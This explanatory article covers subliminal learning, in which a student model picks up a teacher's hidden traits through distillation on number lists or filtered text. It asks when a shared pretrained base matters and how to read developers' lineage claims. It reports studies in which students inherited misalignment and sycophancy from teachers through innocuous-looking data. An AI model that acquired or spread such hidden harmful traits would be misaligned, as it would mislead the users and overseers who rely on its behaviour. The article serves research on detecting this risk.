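# How to tell whether two AI models share a base when their developers do not say

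## What a shared base is and why it matters for distillation

Two AI models share a base when both descend from the same pretrained checkpoint, a copy of a neural network saved at the end of its general training. Developers train more specialised versions from this copy. The question of whether models share a base comes up mostly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A company may sell many of these models under different names and version numbers, and outsiders can seldom tell from the names which ones came from the same checkpoint and which the company trained from scratch.

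Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. This is called distillation. In 2025, researchers reported that distillation can pass on traits that leave no visible trace in the training data, and that this happens mainly when the teacher and student share a base, meaning they are versions of the same underlying model. Anyone judging the risk of training a student on a particular teacher's outputs therefore has reason to ask whether the two share a base, but developers of closed commercial models rarely say.

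### From random numbers to a released model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) as input and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Before training, a program sets the weights to random numbers, called the random initialization. A developer can reproduce these numbers exactly by giving the program the same seed, which is the number it uses to generate them.

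In the next step, pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually followed more probable. At intervals, the developer saves the weights as a checkpoint. Pythia-160M, a small open model that the research group EleutherAI built for study, went through 143,000 such adjustments, and researchers can use checkpoints saved during the process. The weights at the end of pretraining are the base.

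A base can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Many developers follow pretraining with mid-training, a shorter run on selected material such as mathematics, code or long documents. In post-training, they fine-tune the network on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. They then release the model under a product name, perhaps with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation. Each of these stages starts from the weights the previous stage produced rather than from new random ones, so two products released a year apart can come from the same checkpoint.

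It is easy to confuse a shared base with a shared random initialization. The Pythia models make a convenient family tree, because researchers have varied the starting weights and the order of the training text separately:

```
Random weights R
 ├─ pretraining, text order 1 ── Pythia-160M (base)
 │                                ├─ fine-tuning ── Model A
 │                                └─ fine-tuning ── Model B
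 └─ pretraining, text order 2 ── Model C

Random weights R′
 └─ pretraining, text order 1 ── Model D
```

Models A and B share a base. Model C started from the same random weights as A and B but was pretrained on the text in a different order, so its weights developed differently throughout pretraining. It shares a random initialization with A and B, but not a base. Model D is independent of the other three because its starting weights were drawn separately and nobody has copied weights between it and them. This is true even though D was pretrained on the same text in the same order as A's base, which may well make the two behave alike.

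Records of this kind can be wrong even in an open project. For *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) needed models like D and found a published set of Pythia variants that supposedly had different random starting weights. The variants turned out not to have different initialization seeds, so the team had to train replacements.

### The owl experiment

A student model can acquire a teacher's trait from data with no visible link to that trait. Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, and colleagues reported this effect in a 2025 preprint, which Nature published in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They call the effect subliminal learning, though hidden trait transmission is a plainer name.

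The experiment starts with one model, which *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) calls the reference model. The researchers turn a copy of it into a teacher by giving it a system prompt about loving owls. They then ask the teacher to do something unrelated to owls, typically to continue a short series of numbers, and filter out any reply that is not a plain list. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), which followed the original set-up closely, kept only lists of positive integers below 1,000 with a consistent separator, and collected 30,000 per animal. Finally, the researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the reference model, without the owl prompt, on the remaining lists. They ask this copy, called the student, what its favourite animal is.

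In the original work, on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, according to *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release for the paper. A control student, trained in the same way on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, gave that answer 12% of the time. Both figures cover favourite trees as well as animals, not just owls. The control is necessary because fine-tuning on thousands of number lists might by itself change a model's answers about animals. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code. More worryingly, a student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher, one that tended to give harmful answers, began to give harmful answers too.

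The trait does not seem to pass through the meaning of the numbers. *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, in Scientific American, quotes a doubt from Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who thought the researchers might not have removed every meaningful reference to the trait. They had filtered out numbers with known bad associations, such as 666 and 911, and Cloud told the magazine that even the model that generated the lists could not pick out the trait-bearing ones better than chance. Shuffling the numbers also destroyed the effect in the original study, which would be odd if particular numbers simply stood for owls. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the lists from a small teacher, Pythia-160M, with random ones that matched only how often it used each number, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived. So some of the signal can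 be in the frequencies alone, though a human reader would not connect a frequency table of numbers with an animal.

Other groups have repeated the experiment on open models, with effects of very different sizes. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a teacher biased toward cats. Their student answered "cat" 91.1% of the time, against 2.9% for the control student and 3.1% for the model before any fine-tuning. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) tested models that process images as well as text and found a gap of at most about 10 percentage points for animal preferences. Their controls were unusually strict, because they kept a training example only if both the biased and the neutral teacher had answered it validly. The two students therefore saw identical images and prompts and differed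 only in the numbers they learned to produce.

In the original experiments, the trait passed mainly between copies of the same model or between separately fine-tuned versions of one base. This led to the shared-initialization condition, the claim that hidden trait transmission requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights.

### Why the student moves toward the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the pattern. As Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Learning Through Noise*, if teacher and student share their initial weights, one step of training on any output of the teacher moves the student in a direction whose inner product with the teacher's own movement is not negative. The inner product of two lists of numbers is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and it is positive when the lists point in broadly the same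 direction. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write out the core of the argument using only a little matrix algebra.

Write θ for the list of starting weights. The student is at θ. Fine-tuning has moved the teacher a small distance d, to θ + d. Pick any inputs at all and let J be the matrix of output derivatives at θ, which records how much each output changes when each weight changes a little. For small d, the teacher's outputs on those inputs differ from the student's by about

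Jd.

Training the student to imitate the teacher means shrinking that gap. The usual method, gradient descent on the squared gap, adjusts each weight in proportion to its power to shrink it, which amounts to multiplying the gap by Jᵀ (J with its rows and columns exchanged). With a small positive learning rate η, the student's first step is

s = η JᵀJd.

Now take the inner product of this step with the teacher's movement:

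d · s = η dᵀJᵀJd = η |Jd|².

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. The inputs, which can be number lists, code or random noise, affect only its size.

A toy case with two weights and one output shows what the result does and does not guarantee. Let J = (1, 2) and let the teacher have moved by d = (3, −1). The output gap is Jd = 3 − 2 = 1. With η = 0.1, the student steps by s = (0.1, 0.2). Its second weight goes up although the teacher's went down, but the inner product d · s is still positive, at 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The squared distance between student and teacher also falls, from 10 to 9.85. Hatami and colleagues give the general rule that the squared distance changes by |s|² − 2 d · s, so a small enough step brings the student closer whenever Jd is not zero.

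Moving closer to the teacher in weights does not by itself give the student the teacher's preference for owls. The link is easiest to show if the teacher got that preference through one small gradient step on some loss L that is low when the model favours owls. Then d = −a∇L for some positive a, where ∇L is the list of derivatives of L. The student's step changes L by about ∇L · s = −(η/a)|Jd|², which is zero or negative. To first order, imitating the teacher on unrelated data cannot raise the student's owl loss, and will lower it if Jd is not zero.

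Suppose instead that the student starts from other weights, where its matrix of output derivatives is K. The gap between the two models' outputs is now Jd + g, where g is the difference that existed between the networks before the teacher acquired any trait. The student's step becomes η Kᵀ(Jd + g), and its inner product with d is

η [(Kd) · (Jd) + (Kd) · g].

The proof fails here because it relied on multiplying Jd by itself, which gives a square, whereas the product of Kd and Jd can have either sign. In the toy case, a student with K = (−1, 1) would step by (−0.1, 0.1) in response to the teacher's trait. The inner product is −0.4, so the step points away from the teacher's movement. The student also responds to g, which is unrelated to owls and will usually be much larger than Jd.

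Li and colleagues tested this in a small network they could fully control. They trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits, then trained students only to match the teacher's spare outputs, which played no part in that task, on images of random noise. A student with the teacher's starting weights classified 75.16% of real digits correctly, though it had never been trained on one. A student with different starting weights classified 9.52% correctly, about what guessing among ten digits would give.

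Hadley and Gultepe offer an intuition for why language models behave similarly. They suggest that a teacher's preference for owls slightly changes the numbers it generates through accidental, meaningless connections in its weights, and that a student can pick up the preference from those numbers only if it has the same connections. They tested the idea by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise strengthened the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model, whereas it should have weakened the transfer if meaningful associations carried the trait.

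The theorem covers only the student's first step, and real distillation takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the digit experiment step by step and found that the student's training pushed toward the teacher's skill on about 78% of steps. The alignment was very weak, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction. But when they removed the part of each step that pushed toward the skill, the student's final accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, though it imitated the spare outputs just as well.

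A shared start also doesn't ensure that a trait will pass to the student, since |Jd|² can be close to zero for the part of d that holds the trait. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then had students imitate only the teachers' answers about digits. In small convolutional networks, a standard design for images, the students picked up practically none of the confusion, even though they had started from the same checkpoint as the teachers, because the digit answers barely depended on the weights that held the confusion.

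The theorem also does not strictly fit the owl experiment, because a system prompt changes a teacher's outputs without changing its weights, so d is zero. But Blank and colleagues found that the prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the network's internal activations, and that fine-tuning gives the student a closely aligned vector of its own. Adding a fixed vector inside a network has the same effect as changing a constant term among its weights, so the theorem's algebra can be applied, at least approximately, to the prompted teacher. Cloud and colleagues also obtained the effect with fine-tuned teachers, whose weights do change.

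It is more useful to an investigator to extend the argument to two different products. Suppose both were trained from a base with parameters θ, and the teacher is now at θ + d and the student at θ + e. The gap between their outputs is about J(d − e), and the student's step is η JᵀJ(d − e). The same sum of squares appears, so the student still moves toward the teacher. This holds only while both models remain close enough to the base for a single J to describe them. Models with a shared base can meet that requirement even after different post-training. A shared random initialization is a much weaker connection, because all of pretraining separates the finished models from their common starting point.

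The theorem gives a reason to expect transfer between models with the same starting weights, but it does not rule out transfer between other models. Brockers et al. and Tang et al. have both since found transfer between models with different starting weights.

### Four kinds of access

When a base is undeclared, an investigator's options depend first on what the developers have released. If both models have open weights, the investigator has white-box access and can download the weights and compare them directly. The investigator can also rerun the owl experiment with full control over the training. Most research on hidden traits uses open-weight models, including Pythia, Qwen, Gemma and Llama.

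Often only one of the two models has open weights, as when a company plans to train an open-weight student on text from a closed commercial teacher. The investigator can then compute anything about the open model, including the probability it assigns to a passage from the closed model. But the investigator has only black-box access to the closed model, meaning they can send it queries and record the outputs, so they can't compare the two models' weights.

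Some developers keep the weights of both models closed but let customers upload training examples and query a private fine-tuned version. This is enough to run a distillation experiment, and Cloud and colleagues did so through OpenAI's programming interface with GPT-4o and models of the GPT-4.1 class. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) points out that OpenAI does not give details of its fine-tuning procedure, which makes a negative result hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues saw transfer vary widely within one model when they changed only the settings for fine-tuning the teacher, so a trait may fail to appear because of a hidden setting rather than a different base.

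With text-only access, the investigator can only send prompts and read replies. Some interfaces also give the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, which provides more to measure. But a system prompt and random sampling usually affect the replies, so two products with the same weights can answer quite differently. Two unrelated models can also sound alike because they learned from similar data.

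## How far hidden trait transmission needs a shared base

The lack of a shared base makes it safe for one model to learn from another's outputs only if hidden traits need a shared initialization to transmit. Several experiments published in 2026 have weakened this shared-initialization condition. How far it still holds depends on whether the student learns from number lists, ordinary text or the teacher's token probabilities.

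### Failed transfers between models

The shared-base condition rests partly on the theorem, which assumes identical starting weights, and partly on failed experiments. Cloud and colleagues reported the first failures on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. A student trained on numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano picked up the teacher's preference when it was based on the same model, but not when it was based on Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The researchers saw no reliable transfer between different GPT models either, except that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, probably because both came from the same checkpoint. That exception supports the condition only if there is evidence for the common checkpoint besides the transfer itself.

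Blank and colleagues ran the procedure in both directions between Qwen and OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They also trained Qwen2.5 students of several sizes on numbers generated by one cat-loving teacher with 7 billion (7B) parameters. The last two columns show how often the student named the animal as its favourite.

| Teacher | Student | Animal | Before training | After training |
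|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | cat | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | cat | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | cat | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | cat | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | cat | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| OLMo | Qwen | cat | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| OLMo | Qwen | dog | 10.1% | 5.2% |
| OLMo | Qwen | tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% |
| Qwen | OLMo | cat | 1.5% | 1.7% |
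| Qwen | OLMo | dog | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen | OLMo | tiger | 11.3% | 6.2% |

Only the student with the teacher's own base learned to prefer cats. The other Qwen2.5 students share the teacher's family name but did not learn the preference, so a shared product name is a poor guide to the risk of hidden trait transmission.

These results rule out a large effect better than a small one. Blank and colleagues compared each student with the same model before training, but had no control student trained on number lists from a teacher with no favourite. Tang and colleagues found that such lists can make a model less likely to name animals. In one Pythia model, training on them lowered the probability of "dog" from 0.82% to a median of 0.43%. A similar drop in the Qwen and OLMo students could have hidden a gain of a few points, but not one of 65.

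### What a trait needs in order to cross

A small extension of the theorem's algebra shows what could carry a trait between models with different starting weights. For such a pair, the student's first step was ηKᵀ(Jd + g), where K is the student's own matrix of output derivatives and g is the gap between the models before the teacher acquired its trait. A control student, which learns from the teacher's untuned base, takes the step ηKᵀg. The trait is therefore responsible for the difference,

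ηKᵀJd.

Now let t be a small change to the student's own weights that would give it the trait. The extra step leads toward the trait if its inner product with t is positive, and that product is

η (Kt) · (Jd).

Here Jd is how the trait changes the teacher's outputs on the training data, and Kt is how the same trait would change the student's. So, to first order, a trait can pass between any two models if it would shift their outputs in similar ways. The models can have different numbers of weights, provided they use the same tokens. If they are copies of one base, K equals J and t can equal d, which reproduces the sum of squares in the theorem. If they are independent, whether the trait passes depends on the kind of output. A love of owls would probably make any model trained on English more likely to write "feathers", but there is no obvious reason for it to make two independent models favour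 the same three-digit number.

Blank and colleagues came close to measuring this quantity. They extracted steering vectors for ten traits from a Qwen model and an OLMo model, added each model's own vector to its activations, and checked whether the model then predicted trait-bearing outputs better. It did so most reliably when the outputs were its own. Adding OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. With OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, two differently post-trained models from one family, the vectors helped in every combination, although less with numbers than with ordinary text. OLMo's vectors did not help it predict Qwen's ordinary text, which fits less well because common meanings ought to have made some difference there. A single vector may be too crude an approximation of t.

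Hadley and Gultepe propose that the trait travels through accidental connections in the weights, and they conclude from this that the two models must start out very similar. That follows only if training on similar data does not create the same connections in separate models. Tang and colleagues tested that assumption most thoroughly.

### Number lists and independent models

Tang and colleagues studied two forms of distillation. In hard-label distillation, the student learns from the tokens the teacher wrote, as in the owl experiment. In soft-label distillation, it learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Developers need access to these probabilities to use soft labels, which carry far more information per token than hard labels.

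For the hard-label experiments, the researchers used base models with no chat training. They measured a model's preference for an animal as the probability it assigned to the animal's name after unfinished sentences such as "My ideal animal is the". They fine-tuned teachers on 50 such sentences, typically with ten different settings for each pair of models, and had each teacher continue number lists. They then trained students on 10,000 lists from each teacher, using 30 to 56 combinations of student settings. In total, they trained more than 70,000 students on numbers from biased teachers. They also trained control students on numbers from the untuned models.

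The Pythia-160M experiments varied the starting weights and the order of the pretraining text separately. The OLMo-1B experiments varied the starting weights and the collection of pretraining text, using three large public collections (Dolma 1.7, DCLM-baseline and C4). Other experiments distilled between Pythia models of two sizes, and between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures but similar tokenizers.

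Between different models, most combinations of settings gave no clear transfer, so an average could hide a real effect in a minority of runs. The researchers therefore counted exceedances, which are students that give the target animal a higher probability than every control student for the same pair of models and the same animal, including controls with other training settings. To estimate how many exceedances would occur by chance, they regrouped the runs by model pair and student settings, randomly chose one run in each group to treat as the control, and counted again. They repeated this 20,000 times.

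| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs | 95th percentile | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | | |
| Same base | 97% | 35.3 | 86.1 | 98.9 |
| Same random initialization, different text order | 47% | 6.0 | 34.9 | 85.7 |
| Different initialization, same text order | 16% | 1.9 | 8.0 | 29.2 |
| Different initialization and text order | 19% | 0.8 | 9.4 | 61.1 |
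| **OLMo-1B** | | | | |
| Same base | 86% | 9.6 | 30.2 | 50.2 |
| Same random initialization, different text collection | 37% | 2.1 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| Different initialization, same text collection | 48% | 3.4 | 8.1 | 14.1 |
| Different initialization and text collection | 37% | 2.5 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| **Across sizes and architectures** | | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 12.2 | 44.8 |
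| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 7.6 | 18.9 |

Gains are in percentage points over the matched control student. In every row, far more students beat all their controls (exceedances) than chance would explain. For Pythia models that differed in both initialization and text order, 5,010 of 26,879 students did so, while 95% of the random relabellings gave 586 or fewer exceedances. The p-value is the chance of at least this many exceedances if no trait had passed. It is 0.00005 in every row, the smallest value possible with 20,000 relabellings.

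So number lists can transmit a preference between independent models, but they do so much more strongly when the models share a base. The table understates this difference because the median gain of 0.8 points excludes the 81% of students that did not beat their controls. When Tang and colleagues averaged over all runs with matched student settings, dog preferences rose about 45 points more between copies of one Pythia base than between models differing in both respects.

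A shared random initialization helps transmission much less than a shared base does. In Pythia, the preference for dogs rose on average about 7 points more when teacher and student had started from the same random weights than when they differed in both initialization and text order. In OLMo, the researchers detected no benefit. Sharing the order of text did not seem to help independent models either, since the average gain did not differ significantly in a matched comparison. The median in that row is higher than in the row below it (1.9 points against 0.8), but dogs, which generally gave the largest effects, account for about half of its exceedances and only a fifth of those in the row below.

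For someone worried about safety, the rare large gains matter more than the median. Among Pythia models that differed in both initialization and text order, roughly one run in a hundred gained more than 9.4 points, and the largest gain was 61.1 points. A developer who distils between independent models will usually see little or no trait transmission, but cannot count on that.

These results are compatible with the null results of Blank and colleagues. If each of their six trials between OLMo and Qwen had the 14% chance of success that Tang and colleagues found between Pythia and OLMo, all six would fail about 40% of the time (0.86⁶ ≈ 0.40). Even a success would typically add only two or three points. The 14% rate may not apply to larger chat models, but a handful of runs can easily miss an effect this small and infrequent.

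Tang and colleagues are cautious about how far their results apply. They mostly used a very small model and tested simple preferences, for animals and, in a smaller study, for trees and colours. None of the models had been instruction-tuned. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after prolonged training that also damaged the student's general language ability. The damage alone doesn't explain the preference, since control students suffered similar damage without acquiring it, and transfer was statistically detectable much earlier in training. OLMo's language ability barely declined. Still, the larger Pythia figures may not be typical of commercial distillation, where a developer would probably stop before training damaged the student this much.

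### Soft labels and the animal's own name

The advantage of a shared base largely disappears in the soft-label experiments. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned teachers on about 8,000 synthetic documents that casually treated bears, or another animal, as especially well loved. The student then wrote continuations of ordinary text, and at each position it adjusted its probabilities toward the teacher's by reducing

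Σ p_S(v) log [p_S(v) / p_T(v)],

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p_S and p_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities for that token. The sum, called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models agree exactly. For controls, the researchers used placebo teachers, which they had fine-tuned on documents that never mentioned animals.

They ran this among ten Pythia-160M models with the same or different initializations and orders of training text. Every student ended with a stronger preference than its control, and pairs with the same base had no consistent advantage. The researchers then tried 30 pairings of different models across sizes and families and found transfer in 26, counting a pairing as successful if its students gained at least 2 points on average with a 95% interval above zero. The successes included Qwen2.5-0.5B with Qwen3-0.6B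 in both directions, and two Pythia models with an OLMo model trained by the chip company AMD. In 13 of the 30 pairings, the student gained more from a teacher built on the other model than from one built on its own base.

This result is weaker evidence against the condition than it looks, because the signal in soft labels is much less hidden. The researchers removed text that mentioned the target animal, but the sum still includes the token "bear" at every position. A bear-loving teacher gives that token a higher probability in many places, and the student learns to do the same. In the notation above, Jd and Kt both have positive entries for "bear", whether or not the models have anything else in common.

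The researchers tested this by keeping only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and removing 43 animal names from the comparison. Transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M almost disappeared, but some transfer between copies of the same model remained. A shared base may therefore still matter for transmitting whatever soft labels contain besides the trait's own name, although this test covered only one pair of different models and one animal.

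### Shared output layers

Brockers and colleagues asked which parts of the starting weights need to match, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The hidden layers turn an image into a list of 256 numbers, z, which is the input to two output layers, or heads. The class head C scores the ten digits, and the auxiliary head A produces outputs with no assigned meaning.

The procedure was the same as in the digit experiment described earlier, in which the student learns only from the teacher's auxiliary outputs on random noise. Training therefore never changes the teacher's auxiliary head or the student's class head. If teacher and student started with the same two heads, the student could learn to recognise digits even with freshly randomized hidden layers, provided there were enough auxiliary outputs. It did less well than a student that shared all the teacher's starting weights.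 The student could also learn when it had one more or one fewer hidden layer than the teacher, or was a convolutional network.

A little algebra makes this less mysterious. Write z_T and z_S for the teacher's and student's internal lists. Matching the auxiliary outputs means making

A z_S = A z_T.

If A has at least 256 independent outputs, the student can match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on an image only when z_S = z_T. The student then has the same internal representation as the teacher, even if its hidden layers compute it differently. Because C z_S = C z_T, the shared class head turns that representation into the right digits. With fewer outputs, a match on one image leaves z_S partly undetermined, so the student has to learn from many images. Brockers and colleagues got about 83% accuracy from a single auxiliary output given enough noise images.

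When the student's class head was randomized, its accuracy stayed at chance however many auxiliary outputs it had, because training never updated that head. Randomizing the auxiliary head severely weakened transmission, but the student could sometimes recover because training did update that head.

Teacher and student, then, need compatible output layers, and identical starting weights are just the simplest way to get them. It's less clear what this means for language models, which produce numbers and animal names through one output layer. Separately pretrained models don't have identical output layers, but the layers could still be compatible if one model's internal representation were a rotated or stretched version of the other's and its output layer were adjusted to match, because the same algebra would apply. That might explain some of the transfer between independent Pythia models, but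 Brockers and colleagues did not test language models.

### Ordinary text

Most distillation uses text that can carry far more meaning than a list of numbers, and traits have repeatedly crossed between model families through such text. In an early report on the Alignment Forum, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, draganover, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) used normal-looking text to pass on a liking for subjects such as Catholicism, New York City and Ronald Reagan.

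Several of the same researchers followed this up in a larger study, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026). They gave a teacher model a liking for one of four subjects and had it answer everyday instructions briefly. They discarded any answer that a keyword list or a judging model connected with the subject, then trained student models from several families on the rest. The students acquired the liking in nearly all combinations of teacher, student and subject.

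In one set of trials the teacher was Google's Gemma 3, and students trained on answers from an unbiased teacher never named the target. After training on the biased answers, a Llama 3.1 student favoured Reagan 74% of the time and Catholicism 40% of the time. A Qwen3 student favoured them 96% and 12% of the time, and a student from Google's Gemma 4 family 6% and 38%. Judging by product names, being related to the teacher did not predict which student would learn more.

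Other details suggest that much of this signal is in the meaning of the text. Open-ended prompts, such as a request for a story, produced far more effective training data than prompts with a narrower range of good answers. Rewording every answer with another model did not reliably remove the effect, whereas in the original owl experiments, shuffling the numbers destroyed it. The filters also missed traces that a human could recognise. For example, the pro-UK teacher included "bin liners", the British term for trash bags, in a list of things people forget for parties.

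A teacher need not even write the text. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, started with an existing dataset in which each prompt p has a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. They described a behaviour in a system prompt s and used a model to score each example:

w = [log P(r⁺ | s, p) − log P(r⁻ | s, p)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)].

An example scores high if the system prompt makes the model lean more toward the response people already preferred. The researchers kept the highest-scoring examples and trained students only on those. For instance, with a prompt about answering in Spanish, they could select examples that contained no Spanish but still led a student to reply in Spanish. The selected sets worked on models from different families.

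Their explanation is that a very large number of weak associations can add up. They treat each example and each behaviour as a vector, and approximate the log-probability of a response by the inner product of the two. Most examples are unrelated to the behaviour but still lean slightly toward or away from it. Suppose that each of 10,000 selected examples pushes a student 0.05 units toward the behaviour and one unit in some random direction. The pushes toward the behaviour add up to 500 units, while the random ones largely cancel, leaving only about 100, the square root of 10,000.

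This sum grows in any student for which the small pushes point the same way, which is probably why text and numbers differ. In the discussion under *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, one of the researchers suggested that the weak correlations left in filtered text are consistent across models, while those in number strings do not seem to be. In the earlier notation, (Kt) · (Jd) tends to be positive for text because both models learned how words go together from similar human writing. Lecture notes from MIT describe such training as drawing out tendencies the student already has, rather than giving it entirely new information. On that view, the student only needs to have learned roughly the same associations as the teacher, and does not need the teacher's weights.

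The effect also extends to more worrying traits than preferences for particular animals or politicians. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applied the selection method to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and to misalignment. Every student model tested showed more of the targeted trait after training on the selected examples than after training on a random selection from the same data.

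### What an investigator can infer about risk

A shared base increases how much of a hidden trait is transmitted, mainly when the training data has little meaning of its own, but some transmission can occur without one. If a student will learn from a teacher's number lists, finding that the two share a base should greatly increase concern about hidden traits, while finding that they don't should reduce the concern without removing it. For ordinary text or soft labels, knowing whether they share a base is much less informative, since a trait can pass through associations that most language models have in common.

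A shared base does not ensure that a particular trait will pass, either. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals with copies of one Qwen model, and those for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer at all. In those cases, adding the corresponding steering vector to the model did not produce the preference either. The training method matters too. Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the student's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. When Blank and colleagues trained all the weights instead, they found no transfer within any of three models, although Tang and colleagues did find transfer with this method in Pythia-160M.

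Trait transfer can be strong from one model to another and weak in the opposite direction, even though sharing a base is symmetric. In the soft-label experiments, Pythia-160M's preference transferred to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but little transferred from any of them to Pythia-160M. A developer who has ruled out a shared base, or has seen a trait fail to transfer in the opposite direction, therefore still has reason to compare the finished student with a control student.

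## What developers' documents and statements reveal

A developer's account of how it trained a model is the easiest evidence to gather about a shared base, and it can be the most direct. Few closed developers give a full account. The rest publish partial statements, product names and marketing phrases, and an investigator has to judge how strong each one is as evidence.

### What to read, and in what order

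Companies reuse model names, so readers first need to establish which version a document describes. OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3 in December 2024 and released a model under the same name in April 2025. The two scored differently on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, and its organisers reported that OpenAI had confirmed they were different models. The forecasting group AI Futures Project guesses in *Making sense of OpenAI's models* that they also came from different bases. A statement about o3 from early 2025 may therefore not apply to the o3 that customers later used.

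The next sources to check are the technical report and the model card, the short description that accompanies a release. Their most useful passages cover architecture, pretraining and initialization. System cards mostly cover the safety testing of a finished product and usually contain less about starting weights. For open models, the licence may require a notice that names an ancestor. Staff interviews and partners' announcements come later because people speak loosely in them, and it is better to check the recording than to rely on someone's summary. Indirect signs such as price come last.

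| Statement | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "Fine-tuned from X" | Descent from X | X may be the wrong version, or mislabelled |
| "Partly initialized from X" | Some inherited weights | The inherited part may be tiny |
| "Trained from scratch" | No inherited weights | The phrase may refer only to a later stage of training |
| "Built with X" | Some use of X | The developer may have used only X's outputs |
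| "New base model" | A new checkpoint | It may be an old base after mid-training |
| "New architecture" | At least some new weights | Other weights may carry over, or the phrase may describe the product around the model |
| No statement | Very little | Developers stay silent about both old and new bases |

The phrase "new base model" is the hardest to interpret, because people disagree about what counts as new. AI Futures Project considers it plausible that a company would train an old base further on recent web pages and save the result, which AI Futures Project would call effectively a new base. For hidden trait transmission, two models that descend from the old checkpoint still share a base, however the developer describes the later one.

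A developer's silence about a model's base is weak evidence of whether the base was borrowed. A company that paid for its own pretraining run has a reason to advertise it, so silence might slightly favour a borrowed base. Cursor, for example, launched its coding model Composer 2 without naming the open model it was built on. But closed developers disclose so little about training that silence about the base is hardly surprising.

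### Two developers who state their models' ancestry

The model card for Upstage's *Solar Open 2*, an open-weight model with 250 billion parameters, is unusually exact about what the model inherited. Upstage redesigned the architecture of its 102-billion-parameter Solar Open 1 and carried over only the 2.3% of weights that survived the change. It set the remaining weights to random values and pretrained the model on about 12 trillion tokens.

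The two Solar models are therefore not independent, because some weights were copied from one to the other. But they differ much more than two fine-tuned copies of one checkpoint do, and the theorem about identical starting weights doesn't cover them. The percentage of weights copied is also a poor guide on its own to the risk of trait transmission, because it matters which weights a developer copies. In the digit experiments of Brockers and colleagues, students learned from teachers with which they shared only the output layers.

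A notice required by a licence can be true and still mislead readers about a model's base. Upstage's licence for Solar Open 2 requires anyone who releases a derivative to start its name with "Solar" and display the words "Built with Solar". Under the licence, derivatives include models distilled from Solar Open 2 as well as fine-tuned versions of it. A model with the Solar prefix might therefore have learned from Solar Open 2's outputs without inheriting any of its weights.

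Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* explicitly denies that the model descends from another. The company says it pretrained the base, MAI-Base-1, from scratch on 30 trillion tokens, followed by 3.55 trillion tokens of mid-training. It separately denies distilling from other companies' models and describes efforts to remove AI-generated text from the pretraining data. An investigator needs both denials because a model trained from scratch can still have learned from another model's outputs.

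Microsoft AI also uses "from scratch" to describe reinforcement learning that began without any examples of reasoning. The meaning is clear in a detailed report, but a reader of a short announcement could easily take the phrase as a claim about the weights. The denial is also useful because MAI-Base-1 uses OpenAI's o200k_base tokenizer, which Microsoft AI chose to suit its existing tools. An outsider who knew only about the tokenizer might have suspected an OpenAI base.

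### When an open record is wrong

Even developers with nothing to hide can publish the wrong lineage, as happened with the mislabelled Pythia variants described earlier. These three models, labelled weight-seed 1 to 3 in the PolyPythia suite, should have been trained on text in the same order as Pythia-160M but from different starting weights. Tang and colleagues compared the labels with checkpoints from the first steps of training.

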